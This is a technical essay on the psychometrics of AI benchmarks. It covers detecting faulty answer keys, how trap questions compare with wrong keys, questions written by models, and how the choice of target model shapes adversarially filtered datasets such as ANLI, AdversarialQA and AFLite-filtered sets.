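Land and Bikel read the flagged items and found three common sources of error. The most common was a mechanical rule for choosing the key. One coding item asks for a JavaScript function that returns two counts. The keyed reply ends with `return (evenCount, oddCount)`, which returns only the second count. The builders' rule marked it as the better reply because the code had passed the benchmark's unit tests.

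The second source was errors copied from older benchmarks. In one GSM8K item, Marin and his neighbour Nancy each eat 4 apples a day, and the question is how many they eat in 30 days. The key is 150, and the correct answer, 240, isn't among the options in the multiple-choice version. In an MMLU-Pro item, the question is how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along a curved path. The original textbook answer was 209.1 metres, but the key became 198.7 when MMLU-Pro expanded the options to ten, and JudgeBench copied the wrong key.

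Copied errors can also reveal that a model has learned the answer key. One reward model (a model trained to score replies), Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched 78% of the flagged preference keys, while similar models matched 38%. Its developers may have trained it on overlapping data or tuned it too closely to these benchmarks. Land and Bikel couldn't inspect its training data to check.

The third source was items with no single best answer. In one, the first paid hour of a carriage ride costs $15 and "each hour after that is twice the cost". Three paid hours cost $75 if every later hour costs $30, or $105 if the price keeps doubling. The keyed answer is $75, but most models chose $105. All the flagged MATH items listed the same answer twice in different notation.

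### Fantastic Bugs

Truong and colleagues had looked for faulty items a year earlier without fitting an upper limit. They used three statistics that should be positive if one ability drives all the answers:

- The average *tetrachoric correlation* with the other items. This treats each right or wrong answer as a cut-off on a hidden continuous score and estimates the correlation between the hidden scores.
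- The *scalability coefficient*, which adds up an item's covariances with the other items and compares the sum with what chance would produce.
- The *item-total correlation*, which is like the item-rest correlation but leaves the item in the total.

They ranked the items in nine benchmarks by tetrachoric correlation and had people review the 50 most suspicious in each. The reviewers included two medical professionals, a native Thai speaker and a psychologist specialising in mathematics tests. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the 50 items were faulty. On GSM8K, the reviewer found 16 faulty items that an earlier revision of the benchmark had missed.

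Some of these faults were in the grading software. One GSM8K item asks for the price of some popsicles and ice cream bars. The question and the answer key are fine, but the software accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", so models that copied the question's price format lost the point. In a separate check of the first 100 GSM8K items, about 30 were faulty, and grading caused all but two of those faults. Reviewers can't find this kind of error from the question and the key alone, so they also need the models' full replies.

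Like Truong and colleagues' statistics, the forced-limit test needs a large panel of models. Land and Bikel refitted everything on smaller panels that kept the same spread of ability. Precision in the top 100 was 98% with 114 models and 97% with 57, but fell to 90% with 29, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. With seven models, simple disagreement did slightly better than the forced-limit test.

Truong and colleagues also argue that no detector can be best for every kind of fault, because each one assumes something about how a sound item behaves. On GSM8K, each of their three statistics missed faulty items that others found. Flagging an item when any statistic was suspicious caught more faults than requiring all three to agree, but it wasted more of the reviewer's time at the start.

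In an earlier draft, Truong and colleagues illustrated the argument with simulated answers from 100 models to 200 items. They drew each item's discrimination at random between −1 and 1 and counted the negative ones as faulty. Only the fitted discrimination, a, identified these items, and the other statistics did no better than chance. This is unsurprising because about half of the items were reversed, so scores on the rest of the test no longer tracked ability. That share would be extreme for an ordinary exam, but a heavily screened adversarial set could come closer to it.

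On real benchmarks, the choice of detector often matters less. In *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) measured the chance that a detector ranks a random bad item above a random good one. Their new statistic measures how well success on other items predicts success on a given item. On high-school mathematics it scored 0.91, compared with 0.79 for the item-rest correlation. On GSM8K both scored about 0.87, and on five MMLU subjects the item-rest correlation was slightly ahead. The researchers stress that a suspicious score doesn't identify the cause.

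### Wrong keys and traps for strong models

All these detectors have trouble with adversarial items, because a valid trick question can produce the same answers as a question with a wrong key. Suppose one item is the original Monty Hall puzzle, but its key wrongly gives one-half as the chance of winning by switching doors. Another is the altered version from the previous section, in which the host opens a door at random, and its key correctly gives one-half. If strong models answer two-thirds to both items and weak models answer one-half, the two items have identical columns in the response matrix.

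Every statistic computed from those columns, including Δℓ, must then be identical. Recording which wrong option each model chose wouldn't help, and neither would adding more models that make the same mistake. Land and Bikel acknowledge this limit and describe a high Δℓ as a reason to review an item, not to change its key.

In the six flagged GPQA items, weaker models answered almost at random and stronger ones converged on a plausible distractor. One of these items asks which of four pitfalls in genomics are the most common sources of errors that are hard to spot. The answer key lists two, and the leading alternative adds a third. We can't tell from the models' answers whether the third is a trap or a reasonable addition.

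Experts wrote GPQA's wrong answers to tempt non-experts, and reversals are common in it. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) ranked six models by strength, asked each one every question 20 times, and flagged questions on which a stronger model did worse than a weaker one by more than chance would explain. Across three different sets of models, it flagged 48% to 58% of GPQA and 4% to 8% of MATH. If Epoch AI's estimate is roughly right, most of the GPQA reversals can't come from invalid questions. The method also flags small local reversals, and its results depend on the models used. In GSM8K, it flagged 4% of questions with one model family and 28% with a mixed set.

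The hard version of RM-Bench, a preference benchmark, deliberately pairs a terse good reply with a detailed, well-formatted reply that contains an error, to test whether a judge prefers style to substance. Land and Bikel's test flagged 32% of the hard chat items, compared with 15% of the easy ones, in which the good reply is the detailed one. The terse reply was often too short to be useful. One prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays, and the reply marked as better restates the task in one sentence without any code. In such cases the answer key is wrong, though someone who cared only about factual errors might still defend the benchmark.

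The value of a flag therefore depends on how common traps are. Suppose a detector flags all 50 items with wrong keys in an ordinary test, along with five sound questions that are traps. Then 91% of its flags are real errors. If it flags 50 wrong keys and 50 traps in an adversarial test, only half of its flags are real errors. Selecting items that a target model fails can increase the share of both wrong keys and traps, so the 95% from Land and Bikel's benchmarks doesn't carry over to adversarial tests. A builder who deleted every flagged item would also remove the sound questions that strong models find hardest, which would raise those models' scores.

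### Adjudicating flagged items

Adjudication needs evidence beyond the panel's answers. The first step is to have someone solve the question without seeing the key or the models' answers, because knowing either answer makes a plausible argument for it easier to accept. If the new solution differs from the key, the adjudicator can look for the step where they diverge. In the Monty Hall items, that step is whether the host knew where the prize was. Another language model can supply a solution, but it may make the same mistake as the panel.

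A program can sometimes show whether a question is hard or faulty. For the Monty Hall items, it could simulate a million games, discard those in which the host reveals the prize, and count how often switching wins. The two versions give different results, so the program can tell the two items apart, which no analysis of the response matrix could do.

But the program must model the question correctly. A programmer who assumes that the host always knows will confirm the wrong answer to the altered puzzle. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes real cases in which the code that produced the reference answer and the code that replayed it shared an error. A separately written program gives better evidence than a second run of the original.

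Questions that a program can't check need experts. One ThaiExam item asks how many nouns a passage contains. The answer is seven, but the software that scanned the exam misread the Thai numeral for seven as the similar one for three, so the correct option disappeared. A reviewer who couldn't read Thai would probably have missed this. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), physicians agreed with all seven of the automated error findings they reviewed. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if physicians agreed with only 65% of such findings, they would agree with all seven 5% of the time.

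In their revision of Humanity's Last Exam, Zhai and colleagues had outside experts judge each question, answer and written solution separately. Several models then attempted the question eight times each, and internal experts used this evidence to make the final decision. When an item seemed repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, and the internal experts chose between them or combined them.

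They accepted 668 items as released, repaired 1,143 and left 689 undecided. Models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on items whose question or answer had been wrong. Leaving so many items undecided is a strength, because forcing a verdict on them would have added errors. Benchmark builders can apply the same rule to trap questions by keeping only those whose answer key matches an independent solution, and then recording why models miss them.

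### Items that every model fails

An item that no model gets right has no curve to fit, so these methods drop it at the start. Land and Bikel found 27 such items and reviewed them by hand. They judged 22 of the keys wrong and the other five a matter of taste. Fifteen of the wrong keys came from RM-Bench's hard chat set and were mostly terse replies of the kind described above. Four of the wrong keys belonged to versions of a single fraction problem.

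At least one of the 114 models could answer each of most items in those benchmarks, so unanimous failures were unusual. An adversarial benchmark that admits only questions every screening model misses will contain many hard questions along with the faulty ones, so a unanimous failure there isn't enough to conclude that the key is probably wrong.

These items need their own review, which can start by checking whether the models' answers that were marked wrong agree. If unrelated models all give the same long number, the answer key may be wrong or the question may contain a common trap, and an adjudicator should look at it early. If their answers scatter, the question is more likely to be hard or unclear. Later models can also help if one reaches the keyed answer without having seen it.

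Items that every model gets right can also be faulty if the models share the setter's mistake or have memorised the answer key. *Jais 3* (2026) reports an audit that removed 5.3% of 69,168 items from Arabic benchmarks, and notes that its screening can't detect defects in items that all the models answer correctly. Adversarial selection discards most such items.

Until someone resolves the undecided items, a range describes a model's performance more accurately than a single score. Suppose a test has 70 items with confirmed keys and 30 with undecided ones. A model that gets 50 of the confirmed items right and matches three of the undecided keys would score 53% on the test as written. Its true score could be anywhere from 50% to 80%, depending on which of the undecided keys are wrong.

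## Do questions written by models discriminate?

A test with an entirely correct answer key can still fail to separate strong solvers from weak ones. Zheng and colleagues built BenchBench to compare language models as question writers. They made nine test sets from human-written benchmarks in four subjects by varying the language or the use of images. Six models wrote new questions for every set, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast also wrote questions for English computer science.

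The setters worked from a *domain card*, a structured summary of the original benchmark that lists its topics, typical terms and a few sample questions. They wrote in batches, with quotas for topic, format, depth of reasoning, and the mix of standard and adversarial items. After each batch, the software counted the items still needed to meet the quotas and requested them.

"Adversarial" has a weaker meaning in BenchBench than in the earlier sections. The setter was told to write a harder or edge-case question, but it never saw a target model's answers, and a question could stay even if every model got it right.

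A panel of ten models (twelve for English computer science) answered the items under instructions to show no reasoning. Software graded most of the answers by matching them to the key, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the rest, about 22%. Filters then removed items that broke the rules, that could not be graded, or that a judge model flagged as ambiguous, badly posed or wrongly keyed. The judge saw some of the panel's answers, so its verdicts may have depended on how well the panel did. The filters kept 14,893 of the 16,669 items.

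### Rejection and discrimination

For the surviving items that software could grade, Zheng and colleagues computed the item-rest correlation and averaged it for each setter:

| Setter | Items rejected | Mean discrimination | Items with negative discrimination | Panel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 | 7.0% | 83% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 | 7.8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 | 9.5% | 81% |
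| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 | 8.8% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 | 9.8% | 84% |
| Qwen3-Next | 14.1% | 0.189 | 12.3% | 81% |

With a panel of only ten models, chance alone can give nearly a fifth of good items negative values. The observed shares are lower, probably because the whole panel answered many of these easy items correctly, which leaves the correlation undefined. The averages also depend on whether such items are counted as zero or dropped, which the paper doesn't specify.

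Zheng and colleagues' main finding is that setters with more rejected items wrote questions that discriminated less (a correlation of about −0.62). They conclude that many tests look hard because their items are invalid or ambiguous. This is plausible, but the filters had removed the rejected items before anyone measured discrimination, so the explanation holds only if setters with many detected faults also had many undetected ones.

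The pooled comparison has only six setters, so its correlation of −0.62 has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about −0.95 to 0.39. Much of the correlation comes from GPT-5 mini, which had both the fewest rejections and the highest discrimination. Without that model, the correlation is −0.15. Among the eight setters in English computer science, it is about 0.04. In Chinese computer science it is −0.56, but 0.10 without Llama 4 Maverick, which lost 23.9% of its items there.

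The published counts raise further doubts. In English computer science, the filters removed 339 of 2,390 items, or 14%, yet no setter has a reported rejection rate above 10.4%. The retained items listed in the pooled table add up to 5,137 rather than 14,893, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Reanalysing the individual answers would help test the finding.

Models that were good at answering questions were not always good at writing them. Zheng and colleagues scored each setter by its discrimination, with penalties for rejected and negative items, and found a rank correlation of 0.37 between this score and the setter's strength as a solver. If the comparison covers the six shared setters, a correlation at least that far from zero would arise by chance about half the time, so it is weak evidence of any relationship.

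### Adversarial intent

The filters removed adversarial items more than twice as often as standard ones. They also removed more of the items that setters had labelled as requiring deep reasoning, and more of those in complicated formats:

| Type of item | Written | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12,620 | 8.1% |
| Adversarial | 4,038 | 18.5% |
| Shallowest reasoning level | 2,272 | 4.3% |
| Deepest reasoning level | 1,554 | 19.9% |
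| Multiple choice, one correct option | 10,324 | 6.0% |
| Multiple choice, several correct options | 1,397 | 19.8% |
| Structured answer, such as a list or table | 1,439 | 24.0% |

The same models wrote the standard and adversarial items, so the gap must come from the instruction or from something that changed along with it. For example, the models may have put more of their adversarial items at the deeper levels or in the complicated formats. The published totals can't separate these effects because they don't break items down by instruction, level and format together.

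Zheng and colleagues also measured how far the accuracy of the stronger models in the panel fell from standard to adversarial items. On Qwen3-Next's Chinese theory-of-mind items, it fell by 62.1 percentage points, so these models scored at most 37.9% on the adversarial ones. Qwen3-Next wrote about 300 items for that set, so if a quarter were adversarial, the result is based on about 75 adversarial items before filtering.

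Qwen3-Next also had the highest rejection rate and the lowest mean discrimination in the pooled table. This is a reason to check its adversarial items, but the pooled figures cover nine test sets and both kinds of item, so they don't show that those items were bad. In Chinese computer science, Qwen3-Next had the highest discrimination of the six setters, at 0.434.

Zheng and colleagues argue that a fall in accuracy is informative only if the adversarial items are valid and still discriminate. But in the paper and its appendix, they report discrimination and the negative shares only by setter and test set, never separately for adversarial and standard items.

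The pooled average doesn't measure how well adversarial items discriminate on their own. Suppose 22% of Qwen3-Next's retained items were adversarial, the same share as in the whole collection. Its mean discrimination of 0.189 could then combine 0.25 on standard items with −0.03 on adversarial ones, or 0.15 on standard items with 0.33 on adversarial ones. The adversarial items would be useless for ranking models in the first case and more useful than the standard items in the second. The project's release includes each item's label and the panel's answers, so an analyst could calculate discrimination separately for each type.

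Such an analysis would also have to account for difficulty. Standard items that almost every model answers correctly can discriminate only a little, so harder items could separate the panel better without being better written. Comparing adversarial and standard items with similar accuracy would reduce this problem.

### The human audit

Two people independently reviewed a sample of 150 items, 25 from each of the six main setters. Both finished rating 146 items, and at least one reviewer found a fatal flaw in five of those (3.4%). The sample deliberately covered different levels of quality, so this figure doesn't estimate the error rate among the retained items.

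The reviewers agreed on 97.3% of the items, but mostly because they both considered nearly everything acceptable. The percentages imply that five items were flagged as flawed, four of them by only one reviewer. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.32.

Agreement was even worse on the five-point ratings. Alpha was 0.02 for whether the key was correct and −0.88 for ambiguity, where a negative value means the reviewers agreed less than expected by chance. The audit makes it less likely that obvious fatal flaws were widespread, but it can't confirm that the keys were right or that the automatic filters worked. The correlation between setters' rates of fatal flaws and their automatic rejection rates was 0.46, with an interval from −0.57 to 1.00.

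### Family effects

Zheng and colleagues also looked for setter effects among models from the same company and found they were usually modest. Their most detailed figures come from English computer science, where they compared each family's accuracy on its own items with its accuracy on other families' items.

That comparison accounts for ability, because the same solvers answer both groups of items. It does not account for difficulty, so a family that writes easy items will appear to favour itself. A rough correction uses the reported panel averages to subtract how much easier or harder that family's items were for the whole panel. The table gives the results in percentage points, rounded after the calculation.

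| Family | Advantage on own items | How much easier the panel found them | Remaining advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Claude | −9.1 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| Gemini | 1.8 | 2.7 | −1.0 |
| Grok | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Qwen | −3.1 | −4.2 | 1.1 |
| Llama | 1.0 | 2.2 | −1.2 |
| Doubao | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

After this correction, seven of the eight families are within about a point of zero. Qwen's apparent disadvantage becomes a small advantage because its items were the hardest for the panel as a whole. The correction is rough because the panel averages cover only items that software could grade and include each family's own answers.

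Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the exception, answering 79% of its own items correctly and 88% of the others. Difficulty explains only about a third of the gap. Claude answered only 243 of its own items, so the standard error is nearly three points, and because the gap is the most extreme of eight results, it probably exaggerates the true effect. One possible cause is that Claude wrote some wrong answer keys and didn't repeat those errors when it later answered the items. This set shows no sign that models generally do better on their own items by enough to distort a ranking of models whose scores are far apart.

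### Exams written by models and taken by people

School and college exams help separate the effect of having a model write the questions from the effect of adversarial intent, because the people or models writing them weren't trying to defeat anyone. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,686 students in 91 US college classes who took short multiple-choice exams. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the exams for 71 of the classes. The other 20, all in statistics, took questions from a practice exam for Advanced Placement (AP) Statistics, a standardised course for high-school students.

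The model wrote its questions from each class's syllabus, homework and past exams. In a separate request, the same model rated each question good or bad, and early examples of both kinds were added to the prompt for later questions. Once there were 20 good questions, another check removed those with doubtful answer keys and kept the ten rated hardest. All the students had taken the same test at the start of the semester, so Isley and colleagues could place both groups on one ability scale.

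Average discrimination (a) was 1.3 for the model's questions and 1.2 for the AP questions. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.09 to 0.25, so the study found no clear difference. The model's questions were much easier, with 60% of answers correct compared with 39% for the AP questions, even though the procedure had selected the hardest of them.

This suggests that the two sets of questions discriminate about equally well on average, but it isn't good evidence about individual questions. The statistical model required the discrimination parameter, a, to be positive, so it couldn't detect a question that stronger students were more likely to get wrong. Each class that took a model-written exam had only about 17 students, while about 200 students answered each AP question. The fitting method pulls estimates based on little data towards the average, which may be why none of the model-written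 questions had low discrimination, while two of the 24 AP questions did.

The comparison may favour the model for two other reasons. The item curves had no lower limit for guessing, and lucky guesses flatten the curves of hard multiple-choice questions most. The classes studied different subjects and weren't randomly assigned to the two kinds of exam.

A stricter comparison gives the same pupils both kinds of item. Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues did this in *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*, a study for the IEA, which runs the international school mathematics and science test TIMSS. They used GPT-4o to write 96 items in Polish and tested them alongside real TIMSS items on 1,201 fourth-grade pupils. Experts had recommended a third of the generated items, and the rest had only passed basic checks.

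| Problem | Generated items (96) | TIMSS items (95) |
|---|---|---|
| Negative discrimination | 4 | 0 |
| Low discrimination (a between 0 and 0.5) | 11 | 6 |
| Too easy (b below −2) | 14 | 4 |
| Too difficult (b above 2) | 18 | 1 |
| A distractor that under 5% of pupils chose | 16 | 23 |

The generated items were weaker overall, mainly because their difficulty was badly matched to the pupils. The study aimed for about 250 pupils per item, so its negative discriminations are more credible than those from a panel of ten models. However, only four items had negative discriminations. All four were generated, but this would happen about 6% of the time if the source of an item made no difference.

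The row for unused distractors makes the generated items look better than they were, because Muszyński and colleagues didn't check multiple-choice items that at least 85% of pupils answered correctly. Despite their faults, the generated items measured nearly the same abilities as the real ones. The estimated correlation between the two was 0.88 in mathematics and 0.90 in science.

A third of the generated items came from a prompt that asked for a challenging question, which was the closest the study came to asking for adversarial ones. In mathematics, this prompt produced more hard items but also more very easy ones, and it didn't reliably raise difficulty. A writer's claim that an item is hard therefore needs checking against solvers' answers.

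The study also found that around 10% of GPT-4o's output was near-duplicates, which the researchers tried to remove before the test. Even so, pupils' answers to four pairs of items were more closely related than ability could explain, and every item in those pairs was generated by the model. Both mathematics pairs involved the area of a rectangle, and both science pairs involved electrical conduction. Such repetition can raise item-rest correlations, because a pupil who knows one fact gets several items right. A model-written test may then appear to discriminate well while measuring a narrow piece of knowledge.

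### Newer models and weak distractors

Both of those studies used models that are now old. *A Psychometric Comparison of Faculty-Authored and Large Language Model-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* (Damor, Gill and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The model wrote 30 questions on root-canal treatment and related dentistry, and two experienced teachers wrote another 30. Two outside experts, who didn't know who or what had written each question, approved all 60 without changes. One hundred dental interns then took them as a single exam.

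The model's questions discriminated less well than the teachers' questions. Damor and colleagues measured discrimination as the share of the top 27 interns who answered correctly minus the share of the bottom 27 who did. The model's questions averaged 0.16 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.27. None had a negative value, but 11 of the 30 scored below 0.20, compared with two of the teachers' questions.

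This was partly because the model's questions were easy. If 95 of the 100 interns answer an item correctly, its discrimination can't exceed 5/27, or 0.19, even if all five who miss it are in the bottom group. Thirteen of the model's questions were answered correctly by more than 85% of interns, compared with three of the teachers'. On five of the model's questions, each distractor was chosen by fewer than 5% of interns. Experts had confirmed that the questions were accurate, but their approval didn't show that almost nobody would choose the wrong options.

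Results elsewhere in health education are mixed. In *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, 159 medical students answered questions written by AI and by people. Mean discrimination was 0.19 for the AI's questions and 0.29 for the human ones, and three of the AI's questions had negative discrimination. *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology* found no significant difference in discrimination between a fine-tuned model's questions and those written by faculty, though neither set reliably separated stronger students from weaker ones. *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* also found no significant difference in discrimination, but the AI's questions were easier.

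*The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions*, a meta-analysis by Riehm, Nanji and colleagues (2026), also found no significant difference in discrimination. It rated the certainty of the evidence as very low, and most of the studies it covered used ChatGPT 3.5.

These exams suggest that model authorship alone usually produces items that are too easy or have weak distractors, but few that are reversed. So if a large panel finds many reversed items in an adversarial benchmark, the adversarial instruction and the selection process are more likely causes than model authorship. This inference is tentative because the exams ranked people, and a question that separates students who have studied from those who haven't may be trivial for every current model.

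### Can models recognise a discriminating item?

A setter that could recognise discriminating questions could aim to write them, but models appear to be bad at recognising them. In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a dataset of school pupils' answers, models had to choose which of two questions better separated strong pupils from weak ones. Every model did worse than chance, and the best, a reasoning version of Qwen3, was right 46.9% of the time.

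The models were more accurate when the two items differed only slightly in discrimination than when they differed a lot. A partly informed judge would show the opposite pattern. The study suggests that the models confused discrimination with difficulty. The harder item will often be the wrong choice, since nearly all pupils may miss it. A setter told to write harder questions could make the same error.

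*LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) tested 42 models on English reading questions whose discrimination was already known from people's answers. It tried 168 combinations of model and prompt, asking some models to predict discrimination directly and using others' simulated answers to estimate it. The models struggled to measure discrimination. Both studies concern discrimination among people, and predicting which items will separate other models may be easier or harder. Until someone tests that, a builder should choose items based on a panel's answers rather than the setter's assessment.

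## What earlier adversarial collections showed about the choice of target model

When a model writes the questions, both its writing habits and the target model's weaknesses can affect the scores. People wrote the questions in the adversarial collections of 2019 to 2021, so the target's effect is easier to see there. The models of that period are obsolete, but researchers compared several as targets, either by having people write questions to fool each one or by filtering the same set of questions with each.

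### ANLI and AdversarialQA

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built ANLI by giving each crowdworker a short passage and a label. The worker had to write a statement that was definitely correct given the passage, definitely incorrect, or neither, depending on the label. The target model then predicted the label, and the worker saw its probabilities. If the prediction was correct, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Other workers then labelled each statement that had fooled the model, and the test set included only statements whose label they confirmed.

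Nie and colleagues used BERT as the target in the first round and the stronger RoBERTa in the second and third. Before each new round, they added the data from earlier rounds to the target's training set. In the last two rounds, they also trained several copies of RoBERTa from different random starts and picked one at random for each attempt, so that workers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy.

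The checking results fit the earlier arithmetic, in which flawed items make up a larger share of a stronger target's failures. In the first round, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of statements. Other workers confirmed the writer's label in 62% of those disagreements, or 18.3% of all statements. In the second and third rounds, they confirmed it in only about 49% of disagreements. Careless checkers may also have rejected some sound statements. Checking removed most of the flawed items. A linguist who examined 500 retained items from each round found only 3% to 4% ambiguous or debatable.

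The results also show how much a comparison of two models can depend on the target. The versions of BERT and RoBERTa in this table had learned the task from the same two ordinary datasets, SNLI and MNLI:

| Test set | Target | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (ordinary questions) | none | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| ANLI, round 1 | BERT | 0.0% | 47.6% |
| ANLI, round 2 | RoBERTa | 28.9% | 25.4% |
| ANLI, round 3 | RoBERTa | 28.8% | 22.1% |

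BERT's zero is automatic, because it was the target and the test kept only examples it got wrong. The RoBERTa scores are more informative because this version of RoBERTa wasn't a target; the targets were trained on more data. It still did worse than BERT and random guessing (33%) on both rounds written against other RoBERTa models. Even after training on all three rounds, RoBERTa scored 44.4% on the third, behind XLNet, another model of the time, at 48.3%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the workers had found weaknesses common to RoBERTa models, which more examples alone couldn't remove.

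AdversarialQA tests reading comprehension. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) had workers write a question about a passage and highlight the answer in it. The worker succeeded if the model's answer shared too few words with the highlighted one. They ran the procedure separately against BiDAF (an older model), BERT and RoBERTa, producing a test set of 1,000 questions for each.

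Stronger target models led to questions that were harder for people too. Before release, Bartolo and colleagues dropped any test question if none of three other workers gave the writer's answer. They dropped about 12% of the questions written against BiDAF, 15% of those against BERT and 17% of those against RoBERTa. On the remaining questions, people's answers scored 78.5, 76.9 and 73.7 out of 100, respectively, for overlap with the answer key. The lower scores could mean that the questions required harder reading or that they were less clear.

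Some of the questions' difficulty was specific to one training run of the target model. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained each target on the same data with a different random initialization, BERT gave exactly the right answer to 19% of the test questions its earlier copy had missed. The figure was 16% for RoBERTa and 12% for BiDAF. This resembles the single-trial effect described earlier, but here the chance variation came from training rather than from the individual reply.

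Most of the difficulty remained after retraining, and some of it was specific to the type of model. After BERT and RoBERTa had both trained on all the collections together, RoBERTa led by 3.1 points on the questions written against BiDAF and by 2.9 on those written against BERT, but trailed by 1.5 on those written against RoBERTa itself. Being the target therefore eliminated RoBERTa's lead, but there is little sign that it put BERT further behind.

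### How AFLite filters a dataset

Builders can also make a test harder by deleting easy questions from an existing one. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced an algorithm for this called AFLite, which works as follows:

1. The builder trains the target on a small part of the dataset and sets that part aside.
2. The target turns each remaining item into a list of numbers, its internal *representation* of the item.
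3. A program splits the items at random many times. Each time, it trains a simple linear classifier on the representations in one part and uses it to predict the answers to the others.
4. Each item gets a *predictability score*, the share of these predictions that were right when the item was not in the training part.
5. The program deletes the most predictable items above a threshold, often 0.75, and starts again from step 3 until few items pass the threshold or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

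For example, if the classifiers predict an item's label 40 times and are right 34 times, the item's score is 0.85 and the program can delete it.

AFLite removes items that are this easy to predict because they probably contain shortcuts. Such shortcuts were common in SNLI, a dataset in which the task is to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) found in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* that RoBERTa could choose the correct label out of three 72% of the time without seeing the first sentence. After they filtered the dataset using RoBERTa's own representations, its accuracy fell to 48.5%, so the filter removed many of the clues but not all.

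When RoBERTa was given both sentences, its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%, while human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may delete questions that are simply easy as well as those that contain shortcuts. They also filtered the training data, but this accounts for little of RoBERTa's fall, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% on the unfiltered test when trained on a random set of the same size.

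The choice of target again affected the size of the gap between models. RoBERTa led BERT by 1.3 points on the original SNLI. Filtering with BERT widened the lead to 9.6 points, while filtering with RoBERTa widened it to only 5.6.

### Eighteen targets on four datasets

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran the most thorough test of target choice, in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used 18 models both as targets and as solvers. The weakest was a small model trained on a million words, and the strongest were versions of Microsoft's DeBERTa. The datasets were MNLI, SNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

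Phang and colleagues changed AFLite so that it filtered only the test questions. Its classifiers learned from the training questions and then scored the test questions. The solvers trained on the unfiltered training data, so any change in a solver's score came from the selection of test questions. The researchers repeated the filtering and the solvers' training three times and averaged the results.

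Stronger targets produced harder tests for nearly all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but with the strongest DeBERTa as the target, no model scored above 45%. Guessing would give about 33%. Scores on the two common-sense tests fell less and mostly stayed far above chance, perhaps because those tests were already harder for the models and the simple classifiers could delete fewer questions.

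A few of the weakest models did slightly better as the target grew stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models use simple rules of thumb, and that filtering against a weak target keeps questions on which those rules fail. A strong target answers many of those questions correctly, so filtering against it removes them. Wrong labels could add to the effect if weak models sometimes give the wrongly labeled answer when strong models don't.

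The ranking of the models also changed with the target. On MNLI and SNLI, using a strong target changed the ranking greatly. On the common-sense tests, models that did well on the full test still tended to rank higher, but their exact order depended on the target.

Filtering also concentrated the questions that people disagreed about. Each question in MNLI and SNLI has labels from five workers, and the official answer is one that at least three of them chose. The table shows the average share of workers who agreed with the official answer on the questions left after filtering, for some of the 18 targets:

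| Target | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| Smallest model | 87.2% | 85.8% |
| BERT-Base | 81.3% | 79.2% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| Strongest DeBERTa | 73.2% | 73.2% |

Agreement can't go below 60%, because at least three of the five workers must agree, so the fall from 88.5% to 73.2% is more than half the largest possible drop. On the questions the algorithm deleted in its first pass, agreement was about 90% whichever target Phang and colleagues used. They couldn't tell whether the contested questions were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest collecting more human labels for such questions and testing whether models can predict how people's answers divide, because scoring against a bare majority treats one answer as correct even when workers split three to two.

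### Bias against the target or noise near chance

Phang and colleagues offer two explanations for the unstable rankings. One is that filtering is biased against the target model and models like it. The other is that a hard enough test pushes every model's score towards chance, where small random differences determine the order.

The second explanation must account for much of the disorder on MNLI. With the strongest target, all 18 models scored between roughly 35% and 45%, so neighbouring models were on average about 0.6 points apart. If 1,000 questions remained after filtering, the standard error would be 1.5 points for a score near 40% and 2.2 points for the difference between two independent models, so the order of neighbours would be mostly luck. This explanation also fits the common-sense tests, where scores stayed well above chance and the rankings held up better.

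Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full test with its rank after filtering by a target built on the same *base*, meaning the same general-purpose model before training on the task. Nearly all the models fell, many by several places, and none rose on any of the four datasets. Noise can't explain this pattern, because although it would tend to lower models at the top, which have little room to rise, it would also raise some of those near the bottom.

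ANLI supports the same conclusion. The version of RoBERTa trained only on ordinary data scored 22.1% on the 1,200 questions of the third round, about eight standard errors below the 33% expected by chance. A model that far below chance is making the same mistakes as the target. Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained their own panel of models on ordinary data and tested it on ANLI. About half the models scored at chance on the first round. On the second and third, most scored at chance, the largest DeBERTa models did better, and RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance.

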